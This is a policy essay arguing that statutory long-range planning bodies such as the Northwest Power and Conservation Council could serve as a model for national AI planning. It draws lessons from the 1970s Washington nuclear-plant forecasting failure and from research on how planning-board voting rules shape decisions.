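# Statutory long-range public planning bodies as a model for national AI strategy

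## What statutory planning bodies are and why they were created

A statutory planning body is a standing public organisation required by law to publish a long-range plan and revise it on a set cycle. Governments have mostly used such bodies to plan shared systems that take decades to develop, such as rivers, power systems, roads and flood defences. For example, the US states of Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington use the Northwest Power and Conservation Council (the Northwest Council) to plan their electricity supply and the protection of fish in the Columbia River basin.

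Statutory planning bodies have four defining features. First, a law creates the duty to plan, so a government that wants to end the work must repeal the law or, as has happened, cut off the funding. Second, the law sets a planning cycle. The *Pacific Northwest Electric Power Planning and Conservation Act* (1980), for example, requires the Northwest Council to review its plan at least every five years. Third, affected parties hold seats or have some other formal say, and a body that they run or can hold to account is stakeholder-governed. Fourth, the body publishes a plan that typically covers twenty years or more, which lets the people who pay for its decisions compare the forecast with what happened. A royal commission that reports once and disbands lacks the cycle, and a ministry's strategy paper usually lacks the legal duty and the seats for affected parties.

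Few bodies fit every part of this description. US law requires each larger urban area to have a metropolitan planning organization (MPO), a body of local and state officials that plans federally funded transport. Regional groups in Texas plan water supply. The Delta Programme in the Netherlands covers flood protection and fresh water, and the UK's Climate Change Committee advises on cutting emissions. The US Water Resources Council, which Congress set up through the *Water Resources Planning Act* of 1965, is a useful example mainly because of what it lacked.

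| Body | Sector | Founding law | Members | Horizon | Cycle | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest Council | Electricity, fish and wildlife | Northwest Power Act, 1980 | Two from each of four states | At least 20 years | Review at least every 5 years | Nothing essential; utilities and tribes have a say but no seats |
| MPOs | Urban transport | Federal-Aid Highway Acts, 1962 and 1973 | Local elected officials, transport agencies, state officials | At least 20 years | 4 or 5 years | Nothing essential |
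| Texas regional water planning groups | Water supply | Senate Bill 1, 1997 | Representatives of cities, farming, industry, the environment and other interests | 50 years | 5 years | Nothing essential |
| US Water Resources Council | Water and related land | Water Resources Planning Act, 1965 | Heads of eight federal departments and agencies | None set | Two years, or longer if the Council chose | Seats for states and users; a firm cycle; a long-range plan of its own |
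| Dutch Delta Programme | Flood protection, fresh water | Delta Act, 2011 | A government commissioner, working with provinces, municipalities and water boards | 2050, with a view to 2100 | Yearly programme, six-yearly review | A governing board with seats |
| UK Climate Change Committee | Greenhouse gas emissions | Climate Change Act, 2008 | Appointed experts | 2050 | Yearly progress report, five-yearly budget advice | Seats for affected parties; the plan itself, which ministers write |

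The Water Resources Council's founding law set out a planning mandate that looked complete but was loose. It called for an assessment of the nation's water supplies every two years, "or at such less frequent intervals as the Council may determine." States had seats on separate river basin commissions, but not on the Council itself. The commissions drew up basin plans and sent them to the Council, whose federal members added recommendations and passed everything to the President.

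### Five nuclear plants and a forecast

The Northwest Council grew out of a planning failure. From the late 1930s, federal dams on the Columbia gave the region very cheap electricity, which a federal agency, the Bonneville Power Administration (Bonneville), sold wholesale to local utilities and large factories. Regional consumption roughly doubled between 1960 and 1970, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Introduction to the Ninth Northwest Power Plan* (2026), a draft of its next plan. Utilities expected demand to keep growing at that pace, but the good dam sites were running out. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) put their assumption for the 1970s at 7 percent growth a year, which doubles demand every decade.

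In October 1968 Bonneville and a committee of its customers unveiled the Hydro-Thermal Power Program. Between 1971 and 1990 the region was to spend about $15 billion on 20 nuclear plants, two coal plants and another 20,000 megawatts of hydropower. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council has published a detailed history of the episode. Five of the nuclear plants went to the Washington Public Power Supply System (the Supply System), which 17 public utilities had formed in 1957. Its hydroelectric project had a capacity of 27.5 megawatts, while each new reactor was to have at least 1,100.

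Small utilities could not carry that risk, so Bonneville devised a scheme called net billing for plants 1, 2 and 3. A utility would sign up for a share of a plant and assign the output to Bonneville, which would subtract the cost of the share from the utility's power bill. If the share cost $15,000 a month and the utility owed $20,000 for power, it paid Bonneville only the remaining $5,000, so its total payment was still $20,000. Bonneville included the plant's cost in its general rates, so all its customers paid for it, and the obligation to pay held even if the plant never ran.

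A 1972 change in tax rules ruled out net billing for later projects, and plants 4 and 5 went ahead without Bonneville's guarantee. In June 1976 the agency's administrator, Donald Hodel, formally warned customers that Bonneville might not be able to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s. The next month 88 public utilities signed "take-or-pay" contracts, which bound them to pay for the two plants even if the plants were never finished. Seattle's city council voted not to join them. To settle an environmental group's lawsuit, the city had commissioned an independent study, *Energy 1990*, which had predicted that people would use less electricity as its price rose and that conservation could replace much of the new supply.

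The other utilities relied on regional forecasts from the Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee, an association of utilities and large industrial customers. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, later investigated the bonds for plants 4 and 5. The SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions* (1988) recounts that the case for the plants rested on the projected need for their power. But the committee produced the regional forecast simply by checking the arithmetic in each utility's own forecast, adding up the numbers and publishing the total. Bonneville prepared the figures for many of the smaller utilities, so the regional forecast it received partly repeated its own figures.

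Some utilities did not account for the effect of price on demand. Many of the smaller ones had no written guidance beyond a 1965 Bonneville manual, which the agency did not replace until 1982. When a company proposed several sites for one factory, each local utility could count the factory's whole load in its forecast. The SEC (1988) compared the resulting forecasts with actual use. The table tracks the forecasts for mid-1981 to mid-1982 in average megawatts (one average megawatt is one megawatt used continuously for a year).

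| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1981–82 | Excess over actual use (15,105) |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 19,199 | 27% |
| 1975 | 18,492 | 22% |
| 1976 | 18,234 | 21% |
| 1977 | 17,789 | 18% |
| 1978 | 17,555 | 16% |
| 1979 | 17,298 | 15% |
| 1980 | 16,993 | 12% |
| 1981 | 16,105 | 7% |

Each revised forecast was lower than the last, but all of them, including the 1981 forecast, were still too high. The 1974 forecast was too high by about 4,100 average megawatts, more than twice what engineers expected plants 4 and 5 to generate together. Investors saw each new forecast in the bond documents but did not see the pattern of downward revisions.

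The Supply System's cost estimate for the five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. Contractors designed the plants as they built them, so they repeatedly had to tear out or alter finished work. Management also set "tight but attainable" budgets, which the SEC said tended to understate the likely cost. The Supply System's own risk analysis put the chance of staying within the summer 1980 budgets at 20 percent. That November, a quick internal review estimated that the five plants would cost another $4.4 billion, but the managing director rejected the figure and announced an increase of $1.38 billion. The Supply System was also borrowing to pay interest on its earlier borrowing. By the last bond sale for plants 4 and 5, in March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar borrowed went to interest.

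As these costs reached customers, they reduced the demand that had justified the plants. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Bonneville's average wholesale price rose from 0.3 to 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour between 1979 and 1983, and the average retail price rose from 1.7 to 3.2 cents. Growth in consumption fell to about 4 percent a year, and forecasters lowered their expectation for 1980–2000 to 2 percent. The Bank attributed the slowdown to higher prices, though the recession of the early 1980s probably contributed.

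The Supply System stopped building plants 4 and 5 in May 1981, when they were less than a fifth built, and abandoned them in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal authority to sign the take-or-pay contracts. In August the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in US history at that point. Work on plants 1 and 3 stopped when they were 65 and 76 percent complete. Only plant 2 produced power. It started in 1984 and cost $3.2 billion, compared with a planned $465 million.

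Bonneville raised its rates by 107 percent at the end of 1979, then by 61, 54 and 22 percent in three more increases by November 1983. Together, these brought rates to more than six times their earlier level. Its customers will be paying until 2044 for the three plants it backed, one working and two abandoned. The payment for 2020 was about $592 million.

### Why Congress moved the forecast

The default did not cause the 1980 Act, because it came more than two and a half years after President Carter signed the Act in December 1980. That same month, the Supply System was selling another round of bonds for plants 4 and 5. Congress was reacting to rising costs, a doubling of wholesale rates and a public that no longer believed the forecasts. The default and the Act are easy to conflate because Walker (2019), in *The Northwest's Regional Power Plan*, an article for the Northwest Council, names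 the economic fallout from the plants as the event that triggered the law and describes the default in the same passage.

The Act was also a response to a dispute over cheap hydropower. Federal law gave publicly owned utilities priority access to the dams' output. Investor-owned utilities served 60 percent of the region's homes and farms, and their customers paid about twice as much. In a summary sent to customers as the Act became law, the Bonneville Power Administration (1980) described how Portland had sued for a share and how Oregon had passed a law that would let the entire state apply as one public utility. Falling salmon runs were a third source of conflict. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council counts all three crises (hydropower, forecasting and salmon) among the law's origins.

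The original bill would have supported the utilities more than checked them. The conference committee that compiled the forecasts proposed it in 1976 to let Bonneville buy the output of plants 4 and 5 directly. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington introduced it in 1977, but it failed, partly because his hometown utility feared the cost. The version that passed in 1980 still allowed Bonneville to buy power from new plants, but it ranked coal and nuclear plants last in order of preference and required purchases to be consistent with a plan adopted by a new planning council. The council had two years to hold public hearings in each member state and then adopt the plan. The plan had to include a demand forecast of at least twenty years.

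According to Walker, Congress gave the forecast to a new body because it wanted an agency "without a vested interest in selling electricity." This is the Council's account of its own origins, not the legislative record. In its summary, Bonneville presented the Act chiefly as a settlement of the hydropower dispute and still warned of shortages of 2,000 to 4,000 average megawatts in any dry year of the 1980s, but the region had a surplus instead. The text of the Act is better evidence than either account. In it, Congress assigned the forecast to the Council and required it to consult Bonneville and its customers, among others.

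The reasoning can be inferred from what went wrong. The people who produced the demand forecast had little to lose if it was too high, at least until the bills arrived. Utilities risked blackouts and blame if they forecast too little demand, but could pass the cost to their customers if they forecast too much. Some managers wanted their own plants so they would have influence in regional power politics, or feared losing customers to private competitors. Bonneville had publicly committed itself to the building programme, and the forecast also helped sell the bonds.

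The forecasts were bad partly because of their method. Forecasters extended recent growth in a straight line and assumed that customers would put up with any price. A disinterested agency using the same method would also have been wrong. Seattle's study did better because it modelled how customers would respond to price, and independence made it possible to publish the result. Bonneville showed what could happen without that independence. In July 1976, an engineering firm it had hired to study conservation concluded that saving electricity could cost as little as a sixth as much as generating it with new nuclear plants. Bonneville held the report back until October, after the 88 utilities had signed.

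### Savings as a source of supply

The Act also changed what a plan had to compare. Utilities had traditionally taken demand as given and asked which plants to build. The alternative, later called integrated resource planning, compares new supply and reduced demand on equal terms to find the cheapest adequate mix. The U.S. Congress wrote this idea into the Act's definitions, where a "resource" can be either a power plant's output or a reduction in load (demand for electricity) from a conservation measure. A resource is cost-effective if planners expect it to be available and reliable when needed, at a cost to the whole system no higher than that of the cheapest comparable alternative. That cost covers the resource's whole life, including delivery, fuel, waste disposal and any environmental damage that planners can price. Conservation gets a 10 percent advantage, so it is preferred as long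 as saving a kilowatt-hour costs no more than 1.1 times as much as generating one. For example, if a new plant would deliver power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, insulation that saves it at 6.5 cents takes priority. The draft Ninth Plan credits conservation with more than 8,000 average megawatts, which makes it the region's second-largest resource after hydropower. That figure is an estimate because saved electricity cannot be metered directly, so the Act tells planners to take past experience with similar measures into account.

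### The question for AI

AI now presents planners with some of the same difficulties. It needs electricity, water, skilled people and compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models). Some of these take years to build and decades to pay off, and many of the most prominent forecasts of demand come from companies that sell AI, chips or power. A developer who approaches several utilities about one data centre can also cause it to be counted twice, as factories once were.

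The Northwest Council already faces a regional version of the problem, and its draft Ninth Plan lists data centres among the main reasons load has become harder to predict. A mid-term review of its previous plan, adopted in February 2022, warned that the plan's strategy would fall short if the data-centre load materialised. A forecaster with nothing to sell can therefore still underestimate demand, whereas the utilities of the 1970s overestimated it.

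It is an open question whether a body of this kind could work at national scale, for either AI resources or AI risks. An AI resource plan would cover the inputs that AI needs, and it would closely resemble electricity planning. An AI risk plan would aim to prevent or limit harm from AI. The parallel there is much weaker, because planners can measure last year's electricity load but have no comparable measurement for most AI risks. The bodies in the table earned their records on rivers, roads, power and emissions, so the case for a national AI planner modeled on them depends on how closely planning for AI resembles that work.

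## Deciding what a national AI plan should cover

The utilities that ordered five nuclear plants had a plan, and on paper it looked thorough. Its gaps suggest a five-part test for a national AI plan:

1. A forecast with a range. The utilities' association published a single total for each year, so readers could not tell how far demand might fall short of it.
2. Costed alternatives. Planners should price several ways of meeting a need, including using less, before anyone signs a contract.
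3. A test against bad outcomes. Planners should work out how each strategy would fare if demand stalled, prices jumped or construction ran years late.
4. A named party who must act, as Bonneville must under the 1980 Act.
5. A scheduled review against results. A routine comparison of the utilities' forecasts with actual use would probably have exposed the error early.

The test checks only whether outsiders could catch a bad plan, so a plan that passes can still be wrong. For example, the Northwest Council's planners work in all five ways, but electricity demand from data centres may still exceed what their 2022 plan anticipated.

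The same test can apply to an AI risk plan, with different units. The forecast would be a range of likelihoods and degrees of harm, and the alternatives would be ways to prevent the harm. If planners feared that someone would use AI to design a pathogen, they could compare the cost and effect of screening synthetic DNA orders, restricting access to the models, and stockpiling treatments.

### What governments publish now

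None of the five documents in the table passes the whole test.

| Document | Legal status | Forecast with a range | Costed alternatives | Test against bad outcomes | Party who must act | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | White House policy | No | No | No | Lead agencies for many actions, without a legal duty | No |
| US AI R&D Strategic Plan (2023 update) | A 2020 law requires it | No | No | No | Federal agencies, for their own research | Every three years by law; now late |
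| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) | Adviser's report to ministers | No | No | No | Mostly "government" in general | No legal cycle; progress report after a year |
| UK Compute Roadmap (2025) | Ministry policy paper | Yes, to 2035 | A budget, but no comparison of options | Carbon emissions only | The ministry itself | No legal cycle; some evidence revised in 2026 |
| China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) | The legislature approves it | Targets instead | No | No | Ministries and provinces | Evaluation midway |

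The US Action Plan is strongest on naming who should act. It consists of short recommendations, many with a lead agency, as reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting after a presidential order and more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). On electricity, the White House wanted to keep existing power stations open, get more out of existing lines and connect dependable new sources faster, and it called for a "strategic blueprint" for the grid. The plan gives no estimate of how much power AI would need, by when, or what the options would cost.

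Without such figures, outsiders can check activity but not results. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, looked for public evidence on each of the plan's 103 recommendations in its audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). By 27 August 2026 the administration had completed seven and partly carried out 54, and nine more were in progress. The auditors could not verify the other 33. Most of the evidence was paperwork, such as guidance, task forces and funding announcements. On infrastructure, the auditors found no completed data centres, delivered megawatts or measurable cuts in waiting times for permits or grid connections. They blamed this mainly on how hard it has become to build in America. They also suggested that Congress require a regular public report on the 103 recommendations, which would supply part of the missing review.

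The UK government has assessed its own progress in much the same way. In its January 2026 progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted 38 of 50 commitments as met. Li objected in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that such a count rewards activity. The objection has some force, because one of the 50 commitments was to write a plan for AI infrastructure, which the government could complete by publishing a document.

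U.S. law already requires a national AI plan, which a committee of federal agencies had to write by January 2023 and must update at least every three years. The plan must include "goals, priorities, and metrics," and an advisory committee with members from universities, companies and nonprofits must report on progress against those metrics. This comes close to statutory planning, but the plan covers only what federal agencies do, chiefly in research and training, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-chairs the committee that writes it.

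The latest version is the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). Officials judged the 2019 strategies still broadly valid and added a ninth, on international collaboration. As summarized in the law firm DLA Piper's *The US National AI R&D Strategic Plan 2023* (2023), the nine strategies read as research headings, such as ensuring that AI systems are safe and secure, and give a reviewer no quantity to check.

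The next update was due in May 2026. The National Science Foundation had asked for public comments on a new plan in April 2025, and the Action Plan called for one that July, but none seems to have appeared. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported in August that OSTP still owed an AI plan, probably this one. The section of the law that sets the deadline has no penalty for missing it and doesn't assign anyone outside the administration to write the plan instead.

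Legal duties sometimes lead to published strategies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires OSTP to submit a science and technology strategy after each National Security Strategy, and the White House published its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) in August, as required. The strategy lists AI among its priorities but leaves many tasks to unnamed "relevant agencies". In the Action Plan, the White House promised to support open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify), but Stan found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages. The White House is not required to reconcile the two documents.

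China has the firmest planning cycle. The National People's Congress, its legislature, approves each five-year plan, ministries and provinces write their own plans to match, and officials evaluate progress midway. For AI, the current plan builds on a programme called AI Plus. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of 70 percent penetration for AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Targets like these commit officials to an outcome and give them a reason to report that they have reached it, whereas a forecast is meant to show the range of possible outcomes.

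### What has changed since the OECD's finding on compute

In 2023 the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* reported that no country had sufficient data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it. The OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed that governments plan for capacity, effectiveness and resilience. Capacity is how much compute a country has and how much of it people use. Effectiveness is whether the country has the skills, policies and access to use it well, and resilience covers security, sovereignty and environmental sustainability. The blueprint mainly advises governments on what to measure. Executives of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Anthropic, which develops AI models, co-chaired the expert group on compute with a British official. The finding may well have been right, but the executives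 stood to gain if governments decided that they needed more compute.

The finding no longer holds for the UK. In January 2025 DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, recommended a long-term plan for AI infrastructure within six months. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) followed that July. The government aims for at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times the existing capacity, according to RCR Wireless News' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030*. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* includes a McKinsey projection in which demand grows from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to as much as 13.6 gigawatts in 2035.

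The roadmap has also been partly tested against a bad outcome. The corrected version of DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) combines the highest demand projection with a power system that misses its 2050 climate target. This indicates how high emissions could go, but not what would happen to half-built capacity if demand stalled, the problem that ruined the Supply System. DSIT replaced its original environmental estimates in April 2026, but no law requires such revisions. The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, and a successor can drop it without repealing any law.

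Skills data were worse. Clifford found that the last government-funded AI labour market survey dated from 2020, and that an official skills dashboard used 2019 figures for the supply of workers. He asked the government to measure the shortage, but had already proposed training tens of thousands of people by 2030.

### The case for planning, and against it

The most practical argument for planning is that AI companies share infrastructure that none of them can provide alone. A developer can buy its own chips and buildings, but its data centre usually depends on a grid that serves everyone in the region. Someone has to add up the connection requests, remove duplicates and decide which lines to build first. According to the Wilson Center, federal energy regulators have ordered the six regional grid operators under their authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and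 other large loads. The order may fix the connection queue, but it does not settle how much the country should build.

Shared infrastructure can also leave the wrong people paying. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on a line and a power station for one data centre, expecting the owner to pay for them over 30 years. If the data centre closes after ten years, $400 million is still owed, before interest. A utility with 400,000 other customers may charge them an average of $1,000 each to cover it. Customers in the Northwest are in this position until 2044. A regulator can prevent some of the damage without a national plan by making developers pay in advance or sign long contracts. A plan helps decide whether the line and the power station are worth building in the first place.

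The last argument concerns risks that market prices don't reflect. If an AI company's product causes a disaster, its shareholders can lose what they invested, but the harm to everyone else may be far larger. The company therefore has too little reason to spend money on prevention, and competitors may overtake it if it slows down. This argument supports government action on AI risk, but it supports planning in particular only if somebody can estimate the risks well enough to choose between remedies.

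Opponents of planning point out that private firms decide most of the investment. In the UK, Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology adopted the Compute roadmap* puts the public commitment at up to £2 billion by 2030, while RCR Wireless News put recent private investment at £44 billion. Firms also sometimes act where a government only makes proposals. The White House wanted to help create spot and forward markets for compute, where buyers could trade computing time much as they trade oil. The Wilson Center found no such federal market a year later. Meanwhile, Nvidia and six financial institutions had signed preliminary agreements to set up financing platforms that would treat compute as an asset for investors.

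Firms and investors also revise their views much faster than a body on a five-year cycle, a serious problem discussed later. A bad plan may be worse than none, because it can lead many firms into the same mistake.

This argument is strong against a planner who would allocate chips or choose which models to develop, but weaker against one who publishes forecasts and directs only public decisions. The 1970s utilities were also separate organisations spending their own customers' money, and between them they still built plants that nobody needed.

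Clifford argued instead for haste. He conceded that nobody knows what AI will look like in a decade, but he thought underinvesting was much riskier than overinvesting, which made building an "asymmetric bet." Utilities in the 1970s reasoned the same way about blackouts. Clifford may be right, since an unused data centre is a smaller loss than an abandoned reactor, and a company may bear that loss itself. Planners could test his claim by estimating what each mistake would cost and who would pay for it.

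### Lessons from energy and climate policy

Most writing that draws lessons for AI from energy and climate policy looks at policies, not planning institutions. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, offers four such lessons. One is to act on catastrophic risk before anyone can say how likely it is. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2014 that even if the worst climate outcome is improbable, its possible scale justifies a strong response. According to the article, this argument fits AI even better, because some experts fear a catastrophe within several years, while the greatest climate risks are decades away. The shorter timeline also makes AI harder for a planning body. Congress gave the Northwest Council two years to adopt its first plan, which would use up much of the time those experts think is left.

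The other lessons concern who gains and who loses. The article recommends that developers give communities a say and a share of the benefits, as some wind and solar companies now do. One large solar project in Indiana met strong opposition at first, and now brings in millions of dollars in property taxes and lease payments. The article cites a report that local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of data centre investment. It also recommends investing some of AI's profits in a permanent public fund, like the oil funds of Alaska and Norway, and preparing for job losses with measures such as wage insurance and retraining.

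These lessons are useful suggestions about content, and the one on local opposition bears directly on a resource plan, because a forecast will be wrong if it counts data centres that towns refuse to host. But none of the four deals with who should write the forecasts or how to hold a government to its plan. The article ends by observing that many good energy and climate policies are "gathering dust." Another document may also change little unless some agency has to act on it.

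To create British companies at the frontier of AI, Clifford instead recommended something closer to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. Those agencies promoted industries that their governments wanted to grow. A planner with that job has an incentive to make high forecasts, as Bonneville did when it promoted its building programme.

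### Resources, risks or both

A legislature could limit the plan to resources. This is the cautious choice, since planners can measure gigawatts, litres and graduates, and existing bodies have decades of experience with electricity and water. But a resource planner whose only task is to meet demand will treat faster AI development as a given, as utilities once treated electricity demand. If AI's dangers depend partly on how much compute developers have, the planner will affect those dangers without having to consider them.

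A plan limited to risks would fill a larger gap in the United States, where policy relies on companies' promises. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing or government clearance for new models, according to The Washington Times (2026). Unless Congress changed that, a risk planner could publish its findings and direct federal agencies but could not hold back a model.

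Such a planner would already have some work to connect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, has published evaluations of several Chinese models, but the Wilson Center could find no public record of how agencies use the results. The Wilson Center also examined screening of synthetic DNA orders, which the Action Plan was supposed to strengthen. It found neither the new enforcement mechanisms nor the planned channel for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers. The International AI Safety Report, an expert summary of the evidence on AI risks, also assigns no one a task. In each case some of the knowledge exists, but no named party is required to act on it.

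Covering both subjects in one body would let it weigh them against each other, but it would also create a conflict of interest, because an agency that wants data centres to succeed may play down the risks of what their owners do with them. The 1980 Act handled a similar conflict in a way that legislators could copy. The Northwest Council writes a separate fish and wildlife programme, which it must include in its power plan. When the programme calls for sending water past the turbines to help young salmon, the power planners have to find replacement electricity. An AI body could likewise adopt its risk plan first and require its resource planners to work within the limits that plan sets. AI risk planners would have far less to count than biologists tracking salmon, but separate plans would still make it obvious when planners had ignored a risk to meet a construction target.

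### Government needs or the whole economy

A plan for the government's own needs is the easiest to carry out, because the government controls the budget. Clifford divided compute into three kinds: sovereign compute, which the public sector owns or allocates; domestic compute, which private companies run inside the country; and international compute, which the country uses through agreements with partners. He recommended expanding the UK's public research computers at least twentyfold by 2030, but expected sovereign compute to remain the smallest part of the total. The American equivalent, a federal programme that gives academics access to computers and data, has supported more than 600 research teams. Planners could estimate the cost of every item in a plan that covered only public computing, but they would miss nearly all of AI's effect on the grid.

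A forecast has to cover the whole economy, but the duty to act on it can be much narrower. The Northwest Council forecasts demand for all the region's utilities, public and private, but its plan binds only Bonneville's purchases, not the utilities' own. A national AI planner modelled on the Council would estimate everyone's demand but bind only the government's decisions, such as what it buys, which research computers it funds and how it leases public land. These decisions can be significant. The US Department of Energy, for example, has identified 16 federal sites that might host data centres and has selected four for its first round. Under a binding plan, it would have to show that each lease fitted the forecast and say who would pay for the power lines if the tenant left.

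## Choosing the members and the legal form

Once a plan can determine which federal site gets a lease or who pays for a power line, companies, unions and governors will try to influence the people who adopt it. A legislature's three main options for choosing those people are to let governments appoint them, to reserve seats for interests such as farming and industry, and to ask ministers to pick independent experts.

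### Governors, interests or experts

Each of the four governors appoints two members to the Northwest Council, normally for three years, under their own state's law. In Washington, the state senate must confirm both members, and one must live east of the Cascade Mountains and the other west, according to *Power and Conservation Council, Northwest*, from the Washington governor's office.

Most Council decisions need only a majority of the members present. *Regional planning and participation*, the part of the 1980 Act shown under that title on the Council's website, requires the plan to pass with either five of the eight votes, including at least one from every state, or any six. Three states can therefore overrule the fourth, but only if all six of their members agree. Each state has two votes, although Washington has about seven times as many people as Montana. A member who disagrees can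 attach a written statement to anything the Council sends to officials.

Utilities, tribes and consumer groups take part without voting, through public hearings and advisory committees. The Act requires a scientific and statistical committee and lets the Council create others. Where feasible, these others should include governments, tribes, consumer groups and Bonneville's customers. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Advisory Committees and the Power Planning Process* lists ten active committees. One reviews the methods, assumptions and results of the demand forecast, and others cover fuel prices, generating technologies and the Council's computer models. Anyone may attend, and staff aim to pass dissenting comments on to the Council. The Act does not require Council members to know about electricity, so they depend heavily on their staff and these committees.

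In Texas, by contrast, the affected parties vote. The state has 16 regional groups with about 20 volunteers each. The Texas Water Development Board, a state agency, names the first few members of each group, who then choose others. Section 16.053 of the Texas Water Code requires them to ensure "adequate representation" of the public, counties, cities, industry, farming, environmental groups, small businesses, power companies and others. The board says members must represent their own category. State rules, reproduced by Justia, require a two-thirds vote to adopt bylaws. A 2017 law extended the state's open-meetings and public-records rules to the groups and their committees.

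"Adequate" is a loose standard. A group could give one seat to environmentalists and several to cities and water suppliers, and existing members help choose new ones. Texas has a stricter rule for a separate 23-member council on water conservation. Section 10.003 of the Texas Water Code gives one seat to each agency or interest on a list. A fixed list prevents haggling over the number of seats, but legislators have to guess which interests will matter decades later. A list of AI interests from 2015 would probably have left out electric utilities.

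The UK uses the third method for its Climate Change Committee. Ministers in the UK's national governments jointly appoint a chair and five to eight members. The Climate Change Act lists the knowledge the committee should have as a whole, including climate science, economics, energy supply and business competitiveness. Experts don't have a constituency to protect and can follow a technical argument without a briefing. But farmers and power companies have no representatives who agreed to the result, which is one reason to leave the final decision to ministers, as the Act does. Experts can also have conflicts of interest. Many people who understand the most advanced AI systems have worked for the companies that build them, or rely on those companies for computing time.

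### How votes shape plans

Metropolitan planning organizations (MPOs) provide the best evidence on whether voting rules change a plan, because more than 400 of them do the same job with different boards. Most large MPOs give each member government one vote, so a suburb of 30,000 people can have as many votes as a city of 500,000.

Sanchez (2006), in *An Inherent Bias?*, measured the effect on representation in 50 large metropolitan areas by comparing lists of board members collected in 2004 with the 2000 census. Urban places had 56 percent of the residents but 29 percent of the votes, while suburbs had 44 percent of the residents and 55 percent of the votes. State, regional and federal officials held the remaining votes. If the local votes had followed population, the urban share of votes would have doubled to 59 percent. A few boards, including those in Miami and West Palm Beach, favored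 urban places. Across all the boards, 88 percent of members were white, compared with 61 percent of residents.

Sixteen of the boards had some form of weighted voting, but they seldom used the kind that closely follows population. The Washington, D.C., board had used it about six times in 15 years. Cleveland's board required 72 hours' notice for such a vote, and at least once the members settled their dispute before the notice period ended. The option may therefore affect bargaining even when nobody uses it.

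These figures cover seats but not spending. In a statistical analysis that controlled for other factors, *Metropolitan planning organization voting structure and transit investment bias* (Nelson, Sanchez and colleagues, 2004) found that each suburban voting member was associated with a shift of 1 to 9 percent of investment from public transit and other modes to highways. Sanchez later gave the sample as 20 large MPOs and the range as 1 to 7 percent. The researchers called their analysis preliminary, and with only 20 regions it is hard to separate the effect of votes from the greater use of roads in spread-out regions.

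An and Bostic (2019), in *What Determines Where Public Investment Goes?*, used a larger dataset of about 2,500 road projects from 2001 to 2010 that they could map in the four largest MPOs in Texas. They used a conditional logit model to estimate how a city's characteristics change its odds of getting a project, controlling for population, income, commuting, traffic and other factors.

| Region | Largest city's share of votes, 2001 | Rise in a city's odds of getting a project for each extra percentage point of votes |
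|---|---|---|
| Houston | 21% | 45% |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 21% | 39% |
| Austin | 60% | 18% |
| San Antonio | 81% | 6% (not statistically significant) |

One percentage point is a big gain for most of these cities. The average city in the Dallas region had 0.75 percent of the votes, so an extra point would more than double its share. Extra votes mattered least in San Antonio, where one city dominated the board and consistently received the larger projects. Austin's MPO changed its rules during the decade, which allows a partial check. Austin's share of the votes fell from 60 percent in 2001 to 45 percent in 2009, and a city's voting share became a significant predictor of projects only in the second half of the period.

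An and Bostic also interviewed 60 officials and staff from the four regions, who generally said that votes made no difference. Staff scored proposals on congestion, road condition and safety, and the board usually approved their list unchanged. The researchers suspect that staff had already shaped the list to suit the more powerful members. They could not observe this directly, and cities with more votes may have submitted more or better proposals. If the researchers are right, anyone who looks only at how a board votes will miss most of its members' influence.

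The Houston board also shows that votes can be spread fairly evenly among governments but very unequally among residents, so whether the distribution is fair depends on which of the two is compared. An and Bostic cite the board as a good model because it spreads votes among many cities. The Center for American Progress' *Reforming the Governance of Metropolitan Planning Organizations* criticises it because Harris County, which includes most of Houston, has 64 percent of the region's residents but 26 percent of the seats. *How America's Regional Planning Boards Exclude Renters and Transit Users*, by the advocacy group California YIMBY, summarises figures from the Urban Institute, a research organisation, in which Harris County has 1.9 votes per million residents and suburban Galveston County has 16.6.

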